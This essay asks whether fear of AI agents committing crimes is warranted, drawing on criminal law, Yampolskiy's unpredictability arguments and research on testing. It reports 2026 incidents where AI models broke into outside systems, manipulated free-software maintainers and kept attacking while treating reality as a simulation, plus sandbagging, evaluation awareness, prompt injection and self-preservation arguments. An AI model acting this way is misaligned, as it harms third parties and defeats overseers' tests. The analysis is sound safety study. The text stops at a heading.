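# Is fear of malicious criminal acts by intelligent machines warranted?

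## What would it mean for a machine to commit a crime?

People fear both that others will use artificial intelligence (AI) to commit crimes and that AI systems will, without anyone's orders, do things that criminal law forbids. Fiction has long fed the second fear. In the World Economic Forum's 2015 *What happens if intelligent machines commit crimes?*, law lecturers Jeffrey Wale and David Yuratich mentioned the *Terminator* films and the real arrest of a robot for buying drugs. They added that even a machine not built to cause harm could do so by accident or error.

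*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) describes incidents between May and September 2026 in which AI systems reached outsiders' computers during training or testing. These took place at OpenAI and Anthropic, two American developers, and at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Some systems published malicious software, and some invented identities to manipulate the people who maintain free software. Whether any of this counts as crime, let alone malice, depends on distinctions that everyday talk about AI blurs.

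### Chatbots and agents

A chatbot takes in a message and returns text, and the reader decides what to do with it. An AI agent is an AI model that someone has given a goal and tools, such as a web browser, the ability to run code, passwords or a payment card. It then chooses and carries out its own steps. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) gives the example that a chatbot can name the best train from Paris to London, while an agent will also book the ticket. To do that, the agent has to open a booking site, read the timetable, fill in the passenger's details and pay. After each step, the model receives the result and generates the next step. If the site rejects the card or the morning train has sold out, the agent tries something else, and the user may learn of the change only afterwards, or never.

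Definitions of agentic AI differ mainly in how much independence they require. The OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* requires "a degree of autonomy" in perceiving and acting on an environment, with tools as needed. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agents already in use, included only systems able to make consequential decisions without continuous input from the user. For questions of crime, the most important feature is this lack of a human check. A person can read a chatbot's bad suggestion and ignore it, but an agent can act on its own bad suggestion, such as by making a payment or logging in to an account, without anyone watching.

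A user who asks an agent for a ticket authorises it to buy one, but not to charge another customer's account when the user's card fails. The developer also sets limits, through standing instructions that accompany every request, as does the owner of any system the agent affects. An *unauthorised act* is one that goes beyond what the user, the developer or the owner of the affected system allowed. Many such acts are trivial, and many break no law.

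Chatbots can still encourage people to commit crimes. Krook describes the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a companion chatbot in December 2021 that he was an assassin and meant to kill the Queen. The chatbot replied with encouragement. Police later arrested him with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence, and according to Krook, the judge counted the chatbot's words among the reasons for his crime. The plan and the crossbow were Chail's, but an AI agent could carry out more of the criminal conduct itself. Krook points out that an agent with access to a payment card can hire people through online job platforms, who could act for it in the physical world.

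### Crimes with, against and by AI

The most widely used classification, which Hayward and Maas (2021) wrote for criminologists in *Artificial intelligence and crime*, divides the field into crimes with AI, crimes against AI and crimes by AI.

In a crime with AI, also known as misuse, a person intends the offence and uses AI as the tool. In March 2019, for example, fraudsters used voice-imitation software to copy a chief executive's voice and telephoned the head of a subsidiary of a British energy company, who transferred $243,000 to them. According to Maras (2026) in *AI crime*, offenders who use AI gain more efficient operations, wider reach, better concealment and easier entry into illicit markets.

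In a crime against AI, the system is the target. Researchers have shown that stickers on road signs and road surfaces can make a self-driving car ignore a speed limit or swerve towards oncoming traffic. Such an attack can also make the machine look like the culprit. Krook mentions prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that an agent will read. If the agent then empties an account, the person who planted the instructions committed the offence.

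As an example of crime by AI, Hayward and Maas return to the arrested robot, a shopping program called the Random Darknet Shopper that a group of artists ran on a hidden online market. The translator of the article's 2026 Portuguese edition, *Inteligência Artificial e Crime*, adds details from a book by Jacob Turner. The program ran once a week and bought one item at random. Its purchases included counterfeit jeans, master keys of the kind fire brigades use, and ten ecstasy pills. Swiss police seized the computer and the goods. Three months later the authorities dropped the charges and returned everything except the pills, which they had destroyed.

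This is weak evidence of machine criminality. The program chose items at random from a shop that sold drugs and had no aim that drugs would serve, and Hayward and Maas call the outcome expected. Their third category is also broad, since it includes human offenders who use an AI system as a shield. A narrower definition is more useful for judging whether the fear is warranted. From here on, *crime by AI* means conduct by an AI agent that no person ordered and that would be an offence if a person did it knowingly.

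Only some of the agent behaviour that alarms people would be criminal. *A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) separates three grades. Deviant behaviour departs from technical, social or ethical expectations without necessarily breaking a formal rule, as when two agents collude to distort prices on an online marketplace in a way that no law expressly forbids. Unlawful behaviour breaks a codified rule, which may belong to civil or regulatory law, as when agents systematically breach privacy regulations. Criminal behaviour, such as fraud or unauthorised intrusion into computer systems, breaks criminal law.

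The line between deviance and crime depends on legislatures as much as on machines. Price-fixing by managers of competing firms can be a cartel offence, but it counts only as deviance when two programs arrive at it without an agreement. Lemieux and Abouzeid would not call machines "criminal" at all. They describe the agents of 2026 as deviant, arguing that "crime" implies an intent and a culpability that the systems do not have. Campedelli uses "criminal" for a kind of act, whereas Lemieux and Abouzeid use it for an act together with a state of mind, as most of criminal law does.

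### The act and the guilty mind

Most serious offences have two parts. The *actus reus* is the prohibited act or, in some cases, a failure to act. The *mens rea*, or guilty mind, is the mental state the law also requires, such as intending a result or knowing that it will happen. A man who leaves a restaurant with someone else's umbrella has committed the act involved in theft, but he is not guilty of theft if he honestly believed the umbrella was his. Strict liability offences don't require a guilty mind, but they are exceptions. Wale and Yuratich note that the law generally punishes deliberate acts more severely than careless ones.

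A machine can plainly perform the outward part of a crime, the actus reus. If the offence is gaining access to a computer without permission, an unauthorised login fits that description whether a person or a machine typed the password. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) calls it "relatively simple" to attribute an actus reus to an AI system. But the act must be voluntary, and *Artificial Intelligence Crime* (King, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the early literature, reports that scholars have not settled what voluntariness means, which makes it contentious to say that software has it. Krook adds that current law does not recognise an AI system as having the capacity to act at all. These doubts concern legal status and do not affect the factual finding that a given agent did a given thing.

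King and colleagues describe an experiment that shows why a guilty mind is harder to attribute to a machine. Market manipulation requires an intention to deceive. Researchers let a trading program learn by trial and error in a simulated market. The program placed some false orders, of the kind that mislead other traders, and because these were profitable, the learning process reinforced them until they became a regular strategy. A human trader who did this would be deceiving the market, but it is unclear whether the program intended to deceive anyone or merely repeated what had been profitable.

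Krook's answer is that an artificial entity lacks a mind, at least as the law now defines one, and so cannot have a guilty one. Floridi (2019), in *Asking “Whodunnit?” in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*, thought the idea of holding an online bot to account more far-fetched than a robot from *Star Wars* standing trial. On the other side are writers who observe that nobody sees into a human defendant's mind either. Courts infer intent from conduct. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose to do the same for AI, without any claim about consciousness or legal personhood. They would score a system from 0 to 4 on each of five features of its behaviour and take the average:

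- purpose, meaning that its behaviour keeps to a stable objective
- foresight of later consequences
- volition, meaning action that it starts without a prompt
- commitment, meaning that it persists over time and through interruptions
- coherence between its means and its ends

A hypothetical assistant that drafts and revises contracts with little supervision scores about 3.0, in the fourth of their five levels. They acknowledge that nobody has validated the proposed scale. *Operational Agency* (2026) more boldly suggests that a system's goal-directedness could stand in for mens rea, much as courts treat the combined knowledge of many employees as the knowledge of the company. But its example is a system designed to get around copyright protection, so the purpose is largely the designers'.

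The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because neither side credits present systems with an inner life. They disagree about what an AI agent's conduct is evidence of. When a burglar brings a crowbar, the jury infers a plan because it already knows that burglars have minds. Without that background knowledge about an AI agent, a pattern of purposeful behaviour shows only that the behaviour is purposeful. That may be all a safety engineer needs, but it is less than a criminal court requires. The engineer's standard is mostly enough for judging whether the fear is warranted, because an agent that persistently interferes with other people's property to reach a goal is a problem even if it has no mind to blame.

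### One intrusion, told three ways

Much of the argument depends on the difference between malice, recklessness and mistake, which a hypothetical case can show. A user asks an agent to compile last year's prices for a machine part, but one figure is missing from the public sources. The agent finds a password that somebody left on an open web page, logs in to the server of a small manufacturer with no connection to the user, and copies a price list. The server fails, and the firm loses a day's work.

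Suppose the user had mentioned a partner company whose files the agent was free to consult, and the agent had wrongly recorded in its working notes that the server belonged to that partner. The intrusion would then be a *mistake*, because with correct information about the owner, the agent would not have carried it out.

Now suppose the notes record that the server belongs to a stranger and that logging in might disrupt it, but the agent logs in anyway because it still lacks the figure. This is *recklessness*, which means acting despite awareness of a serious and unjustified risk. The agent does not aim to harm the manufacturer, but it gives that harm too little weight to change its next step. It would have left the server alone if it had found the figure on a public page.

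In the last version, the agent already has the figure. It enters the server to damage the firm, or because entry is forbidden. *Malice* here means aiming at harm or wrongdoing, and neither better information nor an easier way to get the prices would remove that motive.

The manufacturer's loss is the same in all three versions, and the server's log may be too. The versions differ in how the agent would have behaved in other circumstances, which outsiders can seldom observe but researchers can sometimes test. Anthropic has applied the label "recklessness" to its own models, and Lemieux and Abouzeid accept it as a name for a pattern of behaviour, without implying that the model has a reckless character. Similarly, the agent's "awareness" in the example means only that certain information appeared in the text the model produced while working.

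### When a fear is warranted

A fear is more warranted when the harm is more likely or more severe, and when the evidence for both is better. Severity can make up for low likelihood, so a small chance that an agent wipes a hospital's records may deserve more concern than the near certainty of more junk mail. A frightening story from one anonymous source should worry people less than a modest finding based on a count of cases.

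There can also be strong evidence that an AI agent did something but weak evidence of why. Lemieux and Abouzeid rated their confidence in both for the incidents of 2026. Of the 16 rows in their table, 13 have a "high" rating for the agent's involvement. Only one has a "high" rating for the explanation, and that row concerns economic experiments on pricing. Their collection cannot show how common such acts are, because it consists of cases that somebody noticed and chose to disclose, and the disclosures rarely include the number of times agents behaved properly.

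Accepting or rejecting the fear as a whole would be a mistake, because it contains three claims: that people will use AI for crime, that AI agents will do criminal things unasked, and that they will do them out of malice. Fraud losses and police cases are evidence about the first claim. The second can be tested through incident investigations and through experiments that record both the number of attempts and the number that went wrong. The third needs evidence about the agents' reasons, which is the scarcest kind. The first two claims don't depend on the third, since a manufacturer whose server an agent has disabled loses the day's work whatever the agent was aiming at.

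One argument against the fear is that an unpredictable system is not necessarily dangerous. A program can surprise its makers and still do no harm if it has neither the means to do damage nor the freedom to use them. An unforeseen action may as easily be a useful discovery as an offence, and designers sometimes want such surprises. King and colleagues give the example of robot swarms that work out their own ways of gathering waste.

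## Which aspects of AI can people not predict or control?

An AI agent is unpredictable, in the sense used here, if nobody can say in advance which specific action it will take, even when they know its goal. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) offers a proof that every superintelligence, a system smarter than any person, is unpredictable in this way.

### A proof by contradiction

The proof is short:

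1. Suppose a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence.
2. That person could then make the same decisions, by doing whatever they predicted the system would do.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions as the superintelligence is as smart as it is.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

The conclusion that people can't predict every decision is much weaker than the claim that they can't predict any. Someone could predict 99 decisions in 100 without contradicting the definition, since the system's superiority might lie in the hundredth. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance and claims only that its accuracy has a limit. A rough forecast is enough for many purposes. For example, a bank that knows an agent tries to get around its spending limit in one run out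 of fifty can decide whether to use the agent without knowing which run it will be.

Step 3 is also open to doubt, because it ignores how the person arrived at the prediction. Someone without any of the system's skill could run a copy of it in identical circumstances, with its random choices fixed, and read off the result. Yampolskiy could reply that the copy did the predicting, which is a fair defence of the proof, but safety doesn't require people to predict unaided. In practice, this is hard to do for an agent on the open internet, because nobody can duplicate the websites and people it encounters.

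In chess, people can predict a strong program's result without predicting its moves. A novice watching the program may face a position with thirty or more legal moves and has little hope of naming the one it will play. A novice who could do so every time could play as well as the program, by the same reasoning as in the proof. But the novice can predict that the program will beat a human opponent and nearly always be right. According to Yampolskiy, the developers of chess and Go programs similarly knew that the program would try to win, but not each move it would make. He cites the term "Vingean uncertainty", after the novelist Vernor Vinge, for being less confident about a smarter agent's exact actions but more confident about the outcome.

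A novice's bet that a chess program will win is safe because the programmers gave it the goal of winning and it can make only legal moves. The bet would be much worse if the program had learned its goal from examples and nobody was sure whether it had learned to win or merely to prolong the game. If it could also break the rules by removing the opponent's queen, the novice might still predict a win but would have no idea how it would happen. An AI agent is more like these altered programs than the real one. Its developer may correctly predict that it will find last year's price for a machine part without foreseeing that it will log in to a stranger's server to do so.

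### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits a computer's ability to inspect an agent's program and certify it as harmless. No single procedure can always determine correctly, for every program, whether it will behave in a certain way, such as producing a particular output. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which either all programs have or none do.

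No checker can always determine whether a program will ever delete a file. If one could, we could take any program that deletes nothing and add a final step that deletes a file. The checker's answer would then show whether the program ever reaches that step, and so whether it ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for every program.

The theorem does not stop anyone from verifying a particular program. In *On Controllability of AI*, a later and more pessimistic paper, Yampolskiy (2020) writes that people can verify the code of a simple tic-tac-toe program and that the program is "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe". The game has fewer than 6,000 legal positions, so a checker can go through them all. A checker may also answer "don't know" about a program, and a cautious operator can then refuse to run it.

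The more immediate obstacle with an AI agent is that verification needs an exact statement of what to verify. A rule for a noughts-and-crosses program, such as "never puts a cross on an occupied square", is exact, but whether an agent "never enters a computer without the owner's permission" depends on contracts and conversations that inspecting its code can't settle. The code would also reveal little, because a modern AI model's behavior comes mostly from billions of numbers adjusted during training, which nobody can read as a list of instructions.

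### Conduct that nobody wrote

Developers train an AI model on examples, reward it for results, and then observe how it behaves, rather than writing its habits line by line. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model does not start out pursuing goals. Training has to make it pursue goals and align those goals with what people intend. It is not clear which of these two results will prove more robust.

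Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos 5, one of the models involved in its 2026 security incidents, shows how uncertain training can be. The company trained two versions, but only one was trained on tasks meant to teach it appropriate limits, such as accepting failure when a task is impossible. The version trained without those tasks did slightly worse in safety tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake.

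After the incidents, Anthropic tested its models for what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that it should stop. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, the released model averaged about 4.1, and a version trained on more of the omitted tasks averaged about 2.8. Developers can therefore influence such habits, but Anthropic found no single root cause for this one. Its newer models also showed less of it, but that improvement was largely unplanned, since the company had not been tracking the habit closely when it trained them.

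Even a finished model can act differently each time it gets the same task, because it generates text by choosing each next piece partly at random. Hägele and colleagues measured how much of a model's error comes from this variation, in most experiments by running each question or task at least 30 times. They divided the error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. If a model gives the same wrong answer all 30 times, its error is all bias, and someone who has seen ten of its answers can predict the eleventh. If its wrong answers are scattered, much of its error is variance. The researchers use "error-incoherence" to mean variance divided by total error. It ranges from 0, when every mistake is consistent, to 1, when no mistakes are consistent.

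Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions call for more reasoning, so difficulty might have explained the result. To check, the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, and found that the longer attempts were more erratic, although about equally accurate. Within one family of models, the larger ones were more consistent on easy questions but not on the hardest, where the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They are extrapolating from models released in 2025, working mostly on tasks with a known right answer. Combining several attempts reduced the variation, but this is little help when an agent's first attempt does something irreversible, such as deleting files.

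Anthropic observed similar variation in a more serious setting. During a security exercise, one of its research models broke into an outside company's system and stopped when it recognised the company as real. When Anthropic restarted the model from that point many times and let it take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of the replays, so someone who read only the original log could have wrongly concluded that the model leaves real victims alone.

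Forecasting from a known rate like this requires an assumption about whether the decisions to stop are independent. If every stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, about half of all runs would have stopped after twelve stretches (0.945¹² ≈ 0.51). If instead a run that has carried on once is likely to carry on again, some runs might never stop. Anthropic does not know which of these is closer to the truth.

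The model's behavior also depends on what it has read most recently. In another set of replays, the company inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of cases when the reminder was the last thing in its text. When one more step followed the reminder, the figure fell to 55%, and with three steps it was 40%. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. The experiment did not test longer gaps, but the runs in the actual incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours of active work, which left plenty of time for early instructions to lose their effect.

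When several agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input, and testing each agent alone leaves out these exchanges. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite Campedelli's warning that interacting agents may together produce results that predictions about single agents do not cover. The agents that attacked the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026 had been exchanging messages on a shared board.

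### Tests that a model can recognise

Developers rely heavily on tests before release to predict how a model will behave. These tests are less informative if the model can tell it is being tested and behaves differently as a result, a problem known as evaluation awareness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers have observed a related pattern in experiments, called sandbagging, in which models perform worse in tests than elsewhere.

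In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI measured how well the company's GPT-5.2 model could recognise tests. They showed records of the model's work to separate copies of it and asked whether each record came from a test or from real use. The copies labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the records from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real use. The copies relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

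Because a model that can recognise a test when asked may not act on that knowledge, the researchers also looked for cases in which the model's reasoning included a statement that it was being tested for safety. This happened in 1.2% to 26.8% of attempts in two groups of safety tests, compared with 0.018% in real use.

A model can act harmfully in the real world while its reasoning treats the setting as a simulation. This differs from the usual worry that a model will behave well under test and badly afterwards. In Anthropic's incidents, some of its models had reached the real internet, but their written reasoning treated it as part of a simulation, and they continued attacking. When Anthropic later recreated the situation artificially, its newest models took severely harmful actions only in runs where their reasoning described the setting as fake. Because the recreated setting was fake, Anthropic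 is cautious about using the result to predict how the models would behave in the real world.

### What the audits missed

Anthropic audits its models before release. Earlier audits had found milder forms of both biased reasoning and recklessness, but nothing to suggest incidents as severe as those of 2026. The company had never tested its models in a security exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real and set a task that could not be solved within the permitted scope.

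No single part of that situation was unusual, but the number of possible combinations grows very quickly. Ten features that can each be present or absent give 1,024 situations. Anthropic has since added this combination to its tests, but it thinks other gaps probably remain and says that building tests that represent actual use is an open research problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reaches a similar conclusion and mentions a study in which models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed about the same.

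Such failures are even harder to find because they are rare. In its first review, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs in which its models could have reached the internet and found three incidents, involving six runs. At that rate, a sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one such run. The search was incomplete, and the company later found a fourth incident.

### How well tests predict real use

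Williams and colleagues also ran a more realistic test. They took users' conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply before its release. They then counted the replies that showed any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After release, they made the same count in real conversations. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

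When the frequency of a kind of disallowed content, such as sexual material, changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for a conventional test built from difficult prompts. Across all the kinds of misbehaviour tracked, the method was right in 84% of cases.

It was less good at predicting how often a given fault would occur. The estimates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. But for GPT-5.4, the newest model for which the researchers checked forecasts against real use, they were no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. The worst estimate, of how often a model would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, was too low by a factor of 21. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and later found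 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and the real environment, which engineers may be able to reduce.

OpenAI made these measurements on its own products, and the forecasts left out its coding agent, Codex. Agents are harder to test in this way because their next step depends on files, websites and other systems that change as they work. Running an unreleased agent on live systems would make the test realistic, but could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another AI model imitate those systems' responses. When that model had access to the original files and records, a separate model asked to pick the real record from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance.

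People still cannot predict very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of 1 million would probably miss. Forecasts from such simulations are therefore most informative about common faults in ordinary chat, whereas the incidents that alarm people have been rare events in long agent tasks.

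### What people can still control

People can control things that they can't predict. The owner of a dog on a lead doesn't know where it will go next, but does know how far it can get. In his 2020 paper, Yampolskiy doubts that the lead would hold for a superintelligence. He distinguishes four kinds of control by the ways a self-driving car might respond to the order "Please stop the car!":

- Under *explicit* control, it stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway.
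- Under *implicit* control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under *aligned* control, it works out that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under *delegated* control, it doesn't wait for an order and stops at a gym, because the passenger could do with the exercise.

A machine that obeys orders literally can be dangerous, but the less literally it obeys, the more it decides for itself. Yampolskiy considers four types of control, from literal obedience ("explicit control") to letting the machine decide, and argues that none can guarantee both safety and human control. Against explicit control, he uses the order "Disobey!", which a machine can neither follow nor ignore without disobeying. This proves that no system can carry out every possible order, but even a perfectly loyal human servant couldn't carry out this one. The argument gives no reason to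 expect a machine to disobey ordinary orders, such as telling a car to brake.

The trade-off between literal obedience and discretion is more important, and it already applies to ordinary agents. People use an agent so that they don't have to specify every step, and the agent decides whatever they leave out. Narrower instructions make it more predictable but less useful. Yampolskiy chose to examine the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and left easier cases to later work. But he accepts that a compromise between capability and control could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk. He says he is aiming for "Safer AI" because he thinks complete safety is impossible.

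The strongest controls on present agents are outside the model. People decide whether to give an agent a password or an internet connection, and without the connection it can't reach a stranger's server. These controls work only if people use them correctly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the internet access in its first three incidents to a misconfiguration at an outside testing partner. In a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute, the testers had granted internet access on purpose.

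People can lose all control over copies of an AI program. Yampolskiy quotes a proof in which someone takes a program that experts have verified as safe, removes its safeguards and distributes the result so widely that nobody can recall it. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download takes this risk, because it can't undo the release.

| Aspect | Human control | What people can do | What remains outside their control |
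|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Direct | Decide whether an agent gets a browser, a payment card or the ability to run code | The ways in which the agent combines its tools |
| Credentials | Direct | Issue, limit and cancel passwords and keys | Passwords that strangers have left exposed |
| Network access | Direct | Cut the connection or allow only listed sites | Faults in the set-up that nobody has noticed |
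| Release | Direct until release | Delay, restrict or withhold a model | Uses that nobody thought to test |
| Learned dispositions | Partial | Change the training tasks and rewards, then test the result | Side effects of training, and conduct in untested situations |
| Choice of means | Hardly any in advance | Narrow the task and rule out particular actions | The route the agent takes among those still open |
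| Copies of published models | Hardly any | Decide not to publish | Copying and alteration by others after publication |

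## Does unpredictability make a system dangerous?

People who fear AI agents often move straight from the fact that nobody can predict them to the conclusion that they are dangerous. Written out, the argument has three steps:

1. Nobody can say in advance which specific actions an AI agent will take.
2. Therefore nobody can rule out that the agent will do serious harm.
3. Therefore the agent is dangerous.

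Step 1 is true of most agents, but step 2 doesn't follow from it. Engineers make lottery machines about as unpredictable as they can, yet we can rule out that one will rob somebody, because it can only release numbered balls. Step 3 has a gap too. Nobody can rule out that a roof tile will fall on a passer-by tomorrow, but few people would call every street with tiled roofs dangerous.

The argument works only if the system can take seriously harmful actions and has some reason to take one of them. A "reason" here is anything that gives the action a real chance of happening, such as a goal it would serve or a tendency left over from training, so the system doesn't need a mind to have one.

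A formula makes the gap easier to see. For each action *a* open to a system, let p(a) be the probability that the system takes it and h(a) the harm it would do. Then:

Expected harm = Σ p(a) × h(a)

Unpredictability depends only on how probable each action is, not on how much harm it would do, and it is highest when many actions are about equally likely. In a lottery with 49 balls, each ball has a 1 in 49 chance of coming out first, but h is zero for all of them, so the expected harm is zero. A program that is certain to wipe a hospital's records is perfectly predictable, and its expected harm is the full harm of losing those records.

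### Wikipedia's editing bots

Wikipedia's volunteers use bots, small programs that edit articles automatically. Trusted editors run them, anyone can read their code, and all of them are meant to improve the encyclopaedia. One of the researchers who studied them reports in the World Economic Forum's *Forget about 'killer robots'* that pairs of bots had been undoing each other's edits for several years without anyone noticing.

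Such a conflict can arise without any malfunction. Suppose two bots have lists with different spellings of a place name. One bot changes the name to its spelling, the other changes it back, and the cycle repeats on the next round. Each bot does exactly what its owner intended. The owners had no effective way to coordinate, so nobody could compare the two lists.

The worst harm was what the researcher calls a massive waste of resources. The bots could only edit articles, and people can reverse those edits because Wikipedia keeps earlier versions. The conflicts also went unnoticed for years, which suggests that they did little damage. This isn't a safe rule in general, since a slow leak of medical records might also go unnoticed for years.

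The same article draws a much more fearful conclusion. It moves from the bots to driverless cars that have learned to drive in different countries and meet at an intersection, and from there to armed robots. The cars could certainly kill people, but that is because they are heavy and fast. Two systems that work against each other waste some computing time on Wikipedia but may cause a crash on the road, so the harm depends on what the systems can do to the people around them. The article also claims, without giving a measurement, that unpredictability grows exponentially with the number of systems.

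The bots show that unpredictable systems aren't always dangerous. But they are no evidence about whether an agent that holds a company's passwords is dangerous. To show that such an agent is harmless, one would have to show either that it can't take harmful actions or that nothing inclines it towards them.

### Danger without surprise

Some software is dangerous because it is reliable. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives the examples of viruses and spyware, which people write to do damage. A program that at midnight overwrites every file it can reach is predictable to its author. A criminal generally wants a tool that works every time, so unpredictability would make it less useful.

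Such a program may be unpredictable to its victims, but it would be dangerous even if they knew what was coming. A hospital with an hour's warning could disconnect its computers. But if it couldn't do so without switching off equipment that patients need, it would suffer the loss despite the warning.

Yampolskiy also imagines a hacker who changes a plus sign to a minus in the goal of a medical system, which then works to increase cancer cases as competently as it previously worked to reduce them. He considers deliberately harmful design the most important problem in AI safety. Critics can reply to warnings about accidents that the accidents may never happen, but they can't say this about a system that somebody has built to do harm. His argument supports the fear of people using AI to commit crimes, but not the idea that unpredictability makes an agent dangerous.

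### The Random Darknet Shopper

The shopping program that Swiss authorities "arrested" in 2015 was unpredictable and, in a small way, criminal, so it might seem to support the argument for fear. The artists Carmen Weisskopf and Domagoj Smoljo, who work as !Mediengruppe Bitnik, built it for an exhibition about the darknet, a part of the internet where buyers and sellers can stay anonymous. They gave it $100 a week in bitcoin to buy items at random on Agora, a darknet market, and the sellers mailed the goods to the gallery, Kunst Halle St. Gallen.

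In Exposing the Invisible's *Anonymity*, a November 2015 interview, Smoljo said the artists were trying to make a piece of art that was out of their control, and Weisskopf described the systems that interested them as "Not intelligent, but autonomous". The program had no preferences and did not learn from its purchases.

According to Kunsthaus Zurich's *Refuse to be Human* (2021), the program bought 12 items between October 2014 and January 2015. Many were harmless, such as the trainers, cigarettes and *Lord of the Rings* books mentioned in The World (2015). The Independent's *Art robot that buys MDMA released by authorities* also lists a baseball cap with a hidden camera and a Hungarian passport. One seller couldn't deliver a handbag and returned the bitcoins. The sixth order was a $48 pack of ten yellow ecstasy pills from Germany. The gallery, next door to a police station, displayed them.

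Splinter's *Robots are starting to break the law* quotes Smoljo telling the *Guardian*, "We are responsible for everything the bot does", but he added that, according to the artists' lawyer, Swiss law protected art in the public interest.

The authorities let the exhibition finish. On 12 January 2015, the day after it closed, the public prosecutor's office of St. Gallen seized and sealed the work. The artists understood that the prosecutor wanted to destroy the drugs before they could endanger anyone, and they protested that the seizure violated artistic freedom. The authorities tested the pills, found MDMA, the active ingredient of ecstasy, and destroyed them. Vice reported that the artists spent three months expecting to be charged with drug possession.

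In the order that ended the case, the prosecutor called possession of the pills a reasonable means of prompting public debate. The exhibition posed a small risk to others, but the public interest in the questions it raised outweighed that risk. A police spokesperson told CNBC that nobody could have taken the pills from the display and that the artists had never meant to sell or swallow them, an explanation Geere repeats in *Robot seized and released after buying ecstasy online*. The decision rested on the artists' purpose and the security of the display, so nobody had to settle whether software can commit an offence.

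Yampolskiy cites a news story about the case as an example of people creating software to commit crimes while shielding themselves from legal responsibility. The example fits badly because these artists publicly accepted responsibility.

The program bought drugs because the market sold them, not because it chose at random. Reason's *Roombas in the Big House?* describes a market with thousands of items for sale, some legal and some not. If a share *s* of the items within the program's budget is illegal, the chance that 12 random purchases include at least one illegal item is 1 − (1 − s)¹². With one illegal item in ten, the chance is 72%. With one in two, it is 99.98%. In an ordinary grocery shop, where *s* is zero, the same program would have bought only legal goods, such as biscuits and washing powder.

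The artists couldn't predict what the program would buy, but they had also limited its budget to $100 a week, so it couldn't have bought an expensive weapon even if the market had offered one.

### Three conditions for a dangerous agent

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that an AI system needs three properties before people could lose control of it with grave consequences:

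- *intelligence*, the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it
- *goal-directedness*, which means preferring some outcomes to others and acting to bring them about
- *affordances*, the range of actions through which it can change the world

Each property is a matter of degree. They illustrate the third with people with locked-in syndrome, who may be highly intelligent but cannot act on the world. They think danger of this kind requires all three properties, so they conclude that removing any one would prevent most forms of it.

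The three conditions correspond closely to the missing premise, and unpredictability is not one of them. Affordances determine which harmful actions a system can take. Goal-directedness can give it a reason to take them, and intelligence helps it find them and carry them out. Bengio and colleagues stress that their scenarios don't involve a machine with malicious intent, "like a fictional villain". A system that is only trying to reach its goal may have a reason to avoid being switched off or to gain more control over its surroundings, because both would help with almost any goal.

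This argument about self-preservation is contested and mainly concerns systems more capable than people. A simpler version applies to ordinary agents. If an agent needs one missing price to finish a report and finds a password that opens a stranger's server, it has a reason to use the password, even without any wish to survive.

The Random Darknet Shopper shows that the three conditions don't cover every kind of harm. It had money and a delivery address but no intelligence, and it bought ecstasy without preferring it to trainers. The conditions describe an agent that persists in a harmful course and finds ways around obstacles. Unplugging the Shopper would have stopped it, and it could not have foreseen or resisted that.

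Removing a condition is also harder than it sounds. Bengio and colleagues point out that even a system without an internet connection can influence the world through the people who read its output. An internet connection alone lets a system do a great deal, since a person could now run an organisation entirely remotely. They propose building a system that only answers questions and has no goals, but acknowledge that a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do next, carrying out each answer and reporting the result.

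### Control through deployment

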